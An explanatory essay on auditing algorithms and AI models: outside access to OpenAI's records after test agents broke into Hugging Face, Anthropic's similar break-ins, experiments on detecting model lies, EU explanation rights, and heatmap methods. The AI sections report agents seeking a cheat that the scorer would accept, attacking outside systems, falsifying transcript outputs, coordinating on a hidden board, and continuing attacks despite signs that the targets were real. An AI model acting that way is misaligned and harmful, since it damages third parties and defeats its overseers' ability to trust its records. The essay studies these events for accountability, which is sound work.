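The national benefits agency discloses less than either city did. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the agency still uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. The agency has not entered the algorithm in the public register. The country's Court of Audit warned in 2025 that fraud investigators could read the notes from its conversations with these parents.

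## Auditors' access to models at AI companies

Amsterdam let journalists write their own tests and ran them on real applications. The companies that build the most capable AI models usually decide what outsiders may examine. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate what the agents had done.

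### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the three researchers' access at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all between 29 July and 16 August.

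They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part and whether OpenAI meant to release them, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

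OpenAI gave the investigators a good deal of outside-the-box access. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised to contact one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems for it. They didn't have even black-box access to the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, meaning they couldn't query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

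OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators marked that cut in the text and stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That statement helps readers without technical training, who could not otherwise judge whether a cut was serious.

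### What the transcripts established

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had a task that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They looked for a way to cheat that the test's automatic scorer would accept, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. No outsider could have discovered this by sending questions to a model, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

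Some of that evidence was unreliable. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In just over 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found commands whose recorded output was false. All of these were small, obvious experiments. The investigators saw no sign of subtler tampering but could not rule it out. OpenAI also copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it.

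The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them a fair selection of transcripts. OpenAI had found the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a set is fine for reconstructing the attack but could leave out agents that used the board for something else. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators then drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this sample that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity but, because many transcripts had gaps, a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

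This is a clever way to check a company's selection without access to its systems. It works because the messages and transcripts are separate records of the same events. However, both came from OpenAI, so the check would not catch a company that had removed material from both to make them match.

If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, which is plausible since many ran to several million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 40 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model had powered the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues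 say they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

OpenAI provided the data, the tool that analysed it and about $400,000 worth of computing power. The investigators took no payment beyond these free credits, as is METR's policy. But they knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this. Their disclosure is also a strong argument for giving auditors a legal right of access, because an auditor who depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle.

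### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, 26 August. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes the outside work as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues", meaning the ways the agents departed from what their developers wanted. This description is accurate but narrower than many readers may have assumed.

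OpenAI's longer technical report contains facts about the company that the outsiders had agreed not to assess. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents using a software server as a message board and as a route into the network. The employees on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Another internal team had noticed the message board in late May. OpenAI detected the later activity on 19 July, after the attack was over.

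OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But Wijk and colleagues did not see its report beforehand or check its claims, so their investigation is good evidence of what the agents did but no evidence of whether OpenAI responded reasonably to the warnings. OpenAI also asked the outsiders to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

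A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for insisting on restrictive terms and "then taking full credit for having an independent investigation". In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. The investigators were more positive, calling OpenAI very forthcoming and saying the exercise set an excellent precedent.

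### Why it matters whether an auditor can query the model

An investigation at another company suggests what the three researchers might have learned from the missing model. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It said at first that the break-ins were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

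Anthropic's researchers then restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

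An outsider who could only read the transcripts might easily have made the same mistake. Wijk and colleagues quote agents at OpenAI that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Without access to the model, the researchers couldn't change one fact at a time to see which ones affected the agents' behaviour, or test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had earlier listed the second question among the things such an investigation could cover.

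Anthropic has agreed to wider terms with METR for an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. The work is to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. Before METR had reported anything, Anthropic, while collecting transcripts to hand over, found a fourth break-in in a set that its own search had missed.

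### What an audit would need for assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared six months before the Hugging Face incident, Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The table compares some of their recommendations with the terms at OpenAI.

| | Recommendation | Terms at OpenAI |
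|---|---|---|
| Subject | The whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions | The agents' behaviour in one incident |
| Questions | Auditors can change the scope as issues emerge | Seven, agreed beforehand |
| Access | Model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit | Transcripts, messages and interviews with nine researchers |
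| Company's influence on the text | It can correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions | It could also remove any non-public information |
| Money | Auditors disclose financial ties and depend less on the company | No payment, but about $400,000 in free computing credits, which the investigators disclosed |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the recommendations describe a long-term system of regular audits, and this was an urgent investigation of an incident the company was still trying to understand. Brundage and colleagues also accept a redacted public report, provided that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, see the full one. The scope of the investigation is harder to excuse, because they warn that an auditor who examines one component in isolation can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, and the seven questions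 separated the agents from the company that had failed to stop them.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it for all leading developers. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks, and they want the most advanced companies to reach it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do a level 3 or level 4 audit.

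Wijk and colleagues did not assign their work a level, but it was clearly far from level 4 on the question of deception. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, which is a reasonable basis for believing the company but much weaker than proof.

*Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more audits. But financial auditors also profit from audits, and that isn't treated as a reason to let companies check their own accounts.

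### An experiment on how much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors access, so it matters how much each kind of access helps an audit. Goyal and colleagues measured this by separately varying three resources: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a small neural network, whose size represented computing power. The researchers trained it on cases where they knew the right answer, tested it on new ones, and ran each combination of resources 64 times.

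Auditors' access ranged from the model's answer alone, to the raw score or word probabilities behind it, to the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the error much more than access to the internals did. A larger auditing network also cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large network, the auditor was quite accurate using only the model's answers.

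Ordinary statistics explains why queries matter so much here. Suppose a model says yes to about half of each group, and an auditor simply compares the two averages. With n queries split evenly between the groups, the typical chance error in the gap is

√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

The error is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. To make the error ten times smaller, an auditor needs a hundred times as many queries, even if they can look inside the model.

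**Altered answers.** The second task was to detect the substituted answers described earlier. The answer alone was useless for this, and the raw score helped only a little. The hidden layer nearest the output improved detection by another 0.06 on average, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Adding these gains to the starting score of 0.5 gives an average of about 0.69 with full access, where 1 is perfect. That is better than guessing but too unreliable to justify accusing a company based on one answer. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little, and a larger network rarely helped.

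The third task was to detect lies by four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model judged whether about 450 statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without those instructions. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Its score is the probability that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply.

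| Access | Transcripts to learn from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 100 | About 0.73 |
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer gave nearly all of the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A network 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But the four models differed a good deal. The auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the text of the replies alone, so a regulator who tested Gemma and decided that auditors didn't need access to a model's internals would have set the wrong rule for Mistral.

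The auditor got these high scores on the kind of lies it had trained on. The earlier average of 0.67 for unfamiliar lies includes some complete failures. In one setting, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. There, the auditor trained on the most data scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. More training data usually made the auditor slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because it had learned signs that appear only when someone tells a model to lie.

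### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can do equally well with less of one and more of the other. This could help in negotiations. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals might offer more queries instead, and for a fairness audit the auditor should probably accept.

Extra transcripts are a much poorer substitute for access when the audit is looking for lies. In the table, 30 times as many transcripts did not quite make up for losing access to one hidden layer, although on Mistral more data could. For altered answers, extra transcripts did not make up for having only the lowest level of access. Anyone drafting an access rule therefore has to decide first what the audit is for. New York's audits of hiring software, which compare selection rates, need far less access than an audit of whether a chatbot deceives its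 users.

The results come from simulated auditors, which limits how far they apply to real ones. A real auditor does not have a thousand similar models with known fairness gaps to practise on, or thousands of replies already labelled as lies. But people can choose their next question based on the last answer, which these networks could not do. Some of the researchers' charts also make the simulated auditor look better than it would be on a typical attempt, because they show the best of the 64 runs as measured on the test cases.

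The experiment also left out training data, documents and logs, although its designers say their method could include them. At OpenAI, nearly all the evidence came from the logs. The investigation there also depended on computing power. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help.

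In a 2025 auditing game, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues recount that investigators with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model through its public interface did not. The game is closer to a real audit than the experiment is, because people investigated without knowing the answer in advance. But it involved one model and a handful of teams, and because the weights and data were provided together, the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. If it was mostly the data, a company could keep its weights private and still allow a good audit.

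### Who has a right to look

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's records with OpenAI's consent. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents the Act requires it to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine.

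These powers may not have covered the whole Hugging Face incident. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The AI Office could ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, but OpenAI could argue that the research model behind most of the attack falls outside the Act. Only the authorities have these powers, so a journalist or an affected citizen can complain to the office but cannot demand anything from the company.

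Researchers have a right of access to data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms must give researchers vetted by a national regulator the data they need to study risks such as the spread of illegal content, and must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking three of the Act's transparency rules, in part because X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example with a program that copies pages. But the right applies to platforms, so it would not have given anyone OpenAI's transcripts.

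Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face incident did not trigger a legal duty to report in the United States. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation, so the duty did not apply. Excluding evaluations makes sense when a test stays inside the laboratory, but not when it reaches another company's servers.

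Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, told Common Dreams that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. They want a federal body that can compel companies to produce documents and testimony and can work with outside specialists such as METR. Besides Blumenthal's letter, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

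Six members of the House from both parties proposed in July that developers of the most powerful models should have to submit them to independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan under which licensed private organisations would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report at least twice a year to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. If an organisation found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

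The piece argues for private verifiers over government testers because the necessary tests don't exist yet and specialists will have to keep rebuilding them. That is a good reason to involve outside specialists, but also to be cautious about what a licence would mean, because a verifier can follow every rule and still miss a danger that nobody knows how to test for. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not warn it of the behaviour behind its break-ins.

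### Secrecy and security

Companies have real reasons to limit access, since their training methods are trade secrets and their records contain personal information. Goyal and colleagues note that even query access can let someone extract a model's training data, get around its safeguards or train a cheaper copy on its answers. The transcripts at OpenAI also described working attacks on other companies, and some of those companies had not been publicly linked to the incident.

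Brundage and colleagues reply that confidentiality is a reason to control access, not to refuse it. A company can show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or use an AI system to summarise what it can't share directly. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

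The investigation at OpenAI mostly supports this reply. Three outsiders read unredacted transcripts in the company's offices, and the limits on quotation protected its secrets without weakening the findings much. The investigators could not assess how OpenAI had handled the alert of 27 June, but secrecy does not explain this, since the company described that alert publicly. A lack of time might explain it, but OpenAI also controlled how much time the investigators had.

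The locked research model is a harder case. OpenAI had good reason not to run it again for visitors, because it had just helped break into the systems of two companies, including OpenAI. As a compromise, outsiders could write the tests and company staff could run them in a securely isolated environment, much as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. The outsiders would still have to trust the results that the staff returned.

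## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

OpenAI chose which outsiders could study its agents and what they could ask, but people in the European Union don't need a company's permission to ask how a fully automated system made a decision that seriously affects them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

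### The credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to explain its reasoning. The agency went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that a trade secret protected the rest.

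The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling was final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK went to court again.

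Vienna's Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (such as CK's date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers.

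CK had good reason to want her credit assessment checked, because she was refused the contract after being assessed as unable to pay €10 a month, even though the score she had received indicated very good credit. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false, and asked the CJEU whether the law entitled CK to enough information to check it.

### What the Court decided

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse.

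Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. People need an explanation they can understand so that they can give their view of the decision and contest it. The GDPR also encourages companies to use visualisations where appropriate, though a heatmap would help only if the applicant could read it.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output.

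Take an invented applicant, Mira, whose credit agency calculates

score = 20 + 0.5 × age + 4 × years at address − 10 × late payments + district points

The agency gives 10 points for some districts and none for others, and the phone operator accepts anyone with a score of at least 40. Mira is 30, has lived at her address for two years, has one late payment on record and gets no points for her district. Her score is 20 + 15 + 8 − 10 + 0 = 33, so the operator refuses her. Four years at the address would have raised it to 41. The agency could tell her that she would have got the contract if she had lived there for four years instead of two. She could understand this without seeing the formula. If she had actually lived there for five years, she would also know that the agency's record was wrong.

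CK still couldn't tell whether the explanation was true. The CJEU did not require the agency to give her the expert's list of other people's scores. It held that she has a separate right to check her personal data, and that if the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had sent her, the agency must explain how it reached the real one. To test that explanation herself, she would need something like the expert's list, or permission to resubmit her data with changes.

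The CJEU ruled that if a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, the company must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case.

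This part of the judgment may help outside auditors most, because it gives someone independent access to the protected details. A judge would probably need an expert to understand them, as the Vienna court did.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to agree or refuse a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The right can therefore apply to a credit agency even if it only supplied the score and the phone operator decided whether to offer the contract. The rule may still not cover a decision by a loan officer who treats the score as one consideration among several.

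The AI Act fills some of this gap. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a person has the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR.

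*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which Article 86 does not explicitly require.

It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act still applies in general from 2 August 2026, but the law firm guide *Digital Omnibus AI*, by SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so, read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk is in a postponed section, so a company could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

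Another provision, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives the company's argument some support. It exempts high-risk systems already in use before the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Anyone refused a contract today by a fully automated system would do better to rely on the GDPR.

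### Explanations from an opponent

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) doubt that post-hoc explanations can serve the purpose of such laws. They accept that these explanations are useful when everyone has the same goal, as when a company works with doctors on a tool for detecting skin cancer. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has no incentive to reveal anything that would help her.

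CK's experience fits this description. The agency has a lasting interest in keeping the trust of phone operators, but little interest in keeping the trust of someone it may never deal with again. Their interests are not completely opposed, though, because an operator loses money when it turns away customers who would have paid, and a company that gives a false explanation may have to answer for it in court. Companies can also give an unhelpful explanation without using a post-hoc method, since "equal weighting" was an ordinary statement about the calculation.

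The argument also depends on the same decision having several explanations. Bordt and colleagues say that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, and they have good evidence that different methods disagree. They applied four methods to one prediction about a person's income. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the person's age, while DiCE gave the largest share to capital gains. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

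The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Two models of diabetes progression agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for the same patient, depending on the model. These were small, standard datasets, and a commercial system with hundreds of inputs would probably allow even more explanations.

Even Mira's simple formula allows several:

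| Change to Mira's data | New score | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| Four years at her address instead of two | 41 | Wait two years |
| No late payment instead of one | 43 | Check whether the record is right |
| A district that earns 10 points | 43 | Ask whether the agency may use her district |
| Aged 44 instead of 30 | 40 | Ask whether the agency may use her age |

All four explanations are true, and each changes only one fact. If the agency sends her only the first, she will probably wait two years without learning that she would have been accepted in another district.

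A court could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to report all four. The CJEU's suggestion is broad enough to allow that, but the list would be unmanageable for a model with 315 variables, like Rotterdam's. Another solution would be to let Mira choose the change. She could ask what her score would have been in another district, though she would still have to trust the answer.

Bordt and colleagues argue that outsiders can reject explanations that have no connection to the model, but have no correct explanation to compare the others with. Whoever provides an explanation can therefore make it misleading, and a rejected applicant may believe that an unfair decision was justified.

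An examiner has to query the model to check the company's explanations. Bordt and colleagues therefore conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless", and that the examiner should ignore them and test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination.

That goes too far. An examiner might find that the agency's model scores women lower than men, but this wouldn't tell CK why the model scored her so low. To find out, the examiner would have to change CK's data and look at the new scores, which would produce a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may resemble explanation methods, but say what matters is that the examiner designs and runs them. Their argument is therefore much stronger against explanations a company provides about itself than against explanations in general.

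They expected much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, like the one Amsterdam built, but knew of no research on how such models fare in disputes. Mira's case suggests that some of the criticism still applies. Her agency's formula is completely readable, yet the agency can still choose which of the four explanations to send. However, anyone with the formula can work out the other three. A formula may be a poor explanation for an applicant, but her lawyer or a court may need it to check the explanation she received.

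### Limiting the company's choice

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) examined whether an auditor could catch a company that selects explanations to suit itself. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the standard the company is supposed to follow. In their example, a lender says it prefers explanations that change as few facts as possible. It tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man, an explanation that changes only one fact.

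Rejected applicants who pooled their letters would have almost no chance of detecting this. An auditor who could rerun the company's stated procedure would do better, but not reliably. In one test, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but in eight of the first 100, the company had passed over a better explanation. Common measures of an explanation's quality were little help, because they often varied more between ordinary runs of the same method than between selective and unselective runs. An auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly learns that the stated procedure could have produced it, but still can't tell whether the company withheld anything.

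Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the company's choices in advance:

- Developers of explanation software should let users control every source of randomness.
- Companies should disclose their full procedure, including all settings, the starting values for any random steps and the amount of computation they used.
- Where randomness is unavoidable, a policy should fix the starting values beforehand or require companies to combine several runs.
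- Auditors should rerun the procedure and see how much the explanations change when they vary its settings.
- Regulators should agree on standards for each sector, such as banking, that cover the kinds of model, the explanation methods and the way to rank explanations.

These measures would make selection harder, but much would depend on how the explanations are ranked. A rule that favoured the fewest changes would leave Mira's four explanations tied, because each changes one fact. Hinns and colleagues require a fixed rule for breaking ties and treat frequent ties as a sign that the standard is too vague.

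A tie-break could also hide the same problem from every applicant. If it favoured changes that people can make themselves, Mira would hear about her late payment or her time at the address, but probably not about her age. That is reasonable if she wants to apply again, but not if she suspects discrimination. A regulator could require a second explanation that states whether changing only the applicant's age, sex or district would have changed the result, and check a sample of these explanations by querying the model.

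## Image classifiers that relied on snow and copyright tags

The company that provided the explanations in CK's case had little to gain by making them clear. Heatmaps have worked best in the opposite situation, when researchers compute them for a model they control and want to find its faults.

### Wolves, huskies and LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a flawed model to see whether people would notice the flaw. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model then labelled 60 other photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

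They explained its answers with LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. For a photograph, LIME works like this:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It sends every copy to the model and records the answer.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the model's answer from the patches that are still visible.
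5. It shows the patches with the largest weights in that formula.

Suppose a photograph has only three patches, and the model gives these probabilities that it shows a wolf:

| Visible patches | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Snow, face and trees | 0.90 |
| Snow and face | 0.85 |
| Snow and trees | 0.80 |
| Face and trees | 0.20 |

If each patch counts as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, one formula fits all four answers:

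probability = 0.05 + 0.70 × snow + 0.10 × face + 0.05 × trees

LIME would highlight the snow. A real model's answers rarely fit so neatly, so LIME looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

error = Σ closeness × (model's answer − formula's answer)²

The formula matches the model most closely on copies that resemble the original photograph, so it describes how the model treats very similar pictures and may be wrong about others. LIME needs only black-box access.

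The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the model's answers, eight of which were correct. The model had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

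| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group that saw the photographs again without explanations. Students asked the same question twice may have suspected that their first answer was wrong, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. This is unlikely to explain all 13 of the extra students who named it, but a control group would have settled the matter. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, also object that the scenario was very simple and the bias obvious.

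Ribeiro and colleagues chose students with this training because the task requires some familiarity with misleading correlations. It is therefore hard to infer from the result what a journalist or a judge would have noticed. People without such training did well with LIME in the paper's other trials, but those trials used text and had no comparison group working without explanations.

### The horse classifier

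In the husky experiment, the researchers planted the shortcut themselves. A more impressive case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs used for years to compare image classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier. The two scored almost equally well on horses, with 81.6% and 80.5% on a standard measure. But the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the older model's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the photograph.

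The team computed these heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's final score and passes it back towards the pixels, one layer at a time. Each unit in the network divides its share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

share of unit i = Σ (i's contribution to j ÷ all contributions to j) × share of j

The sum runs over every unit j that receives input from unit i. Suppose two intermediate units contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to a wolf score of 2.0. Snow supplies 80% of the first unit's input and 20% of the second's, and the snout supplies the rest.

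snow: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3

snout: 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7

The shares add up to 2.0 again. In a real model, positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel out, and dividing by the tiny remainder gives absurdly large shares, so researchers adjust the rule. For the horse classifier, Bach and colleagues chose a version whose shares no longer add up exactly, because its heatmaps did better in tests that scrambled the highlighted areas. Unlike LIME, the method requires white-box access.

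*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the model depended heavily on the copyright tag. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one photograph, the model no longer recognised a horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

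They published only a few of these edited pictures, but they also compared the models' results on test photographs with and without a tag. The older model recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged ones, but the neural network did not. The photographs had been in wide use for almost a decade before anyone reported the problem.

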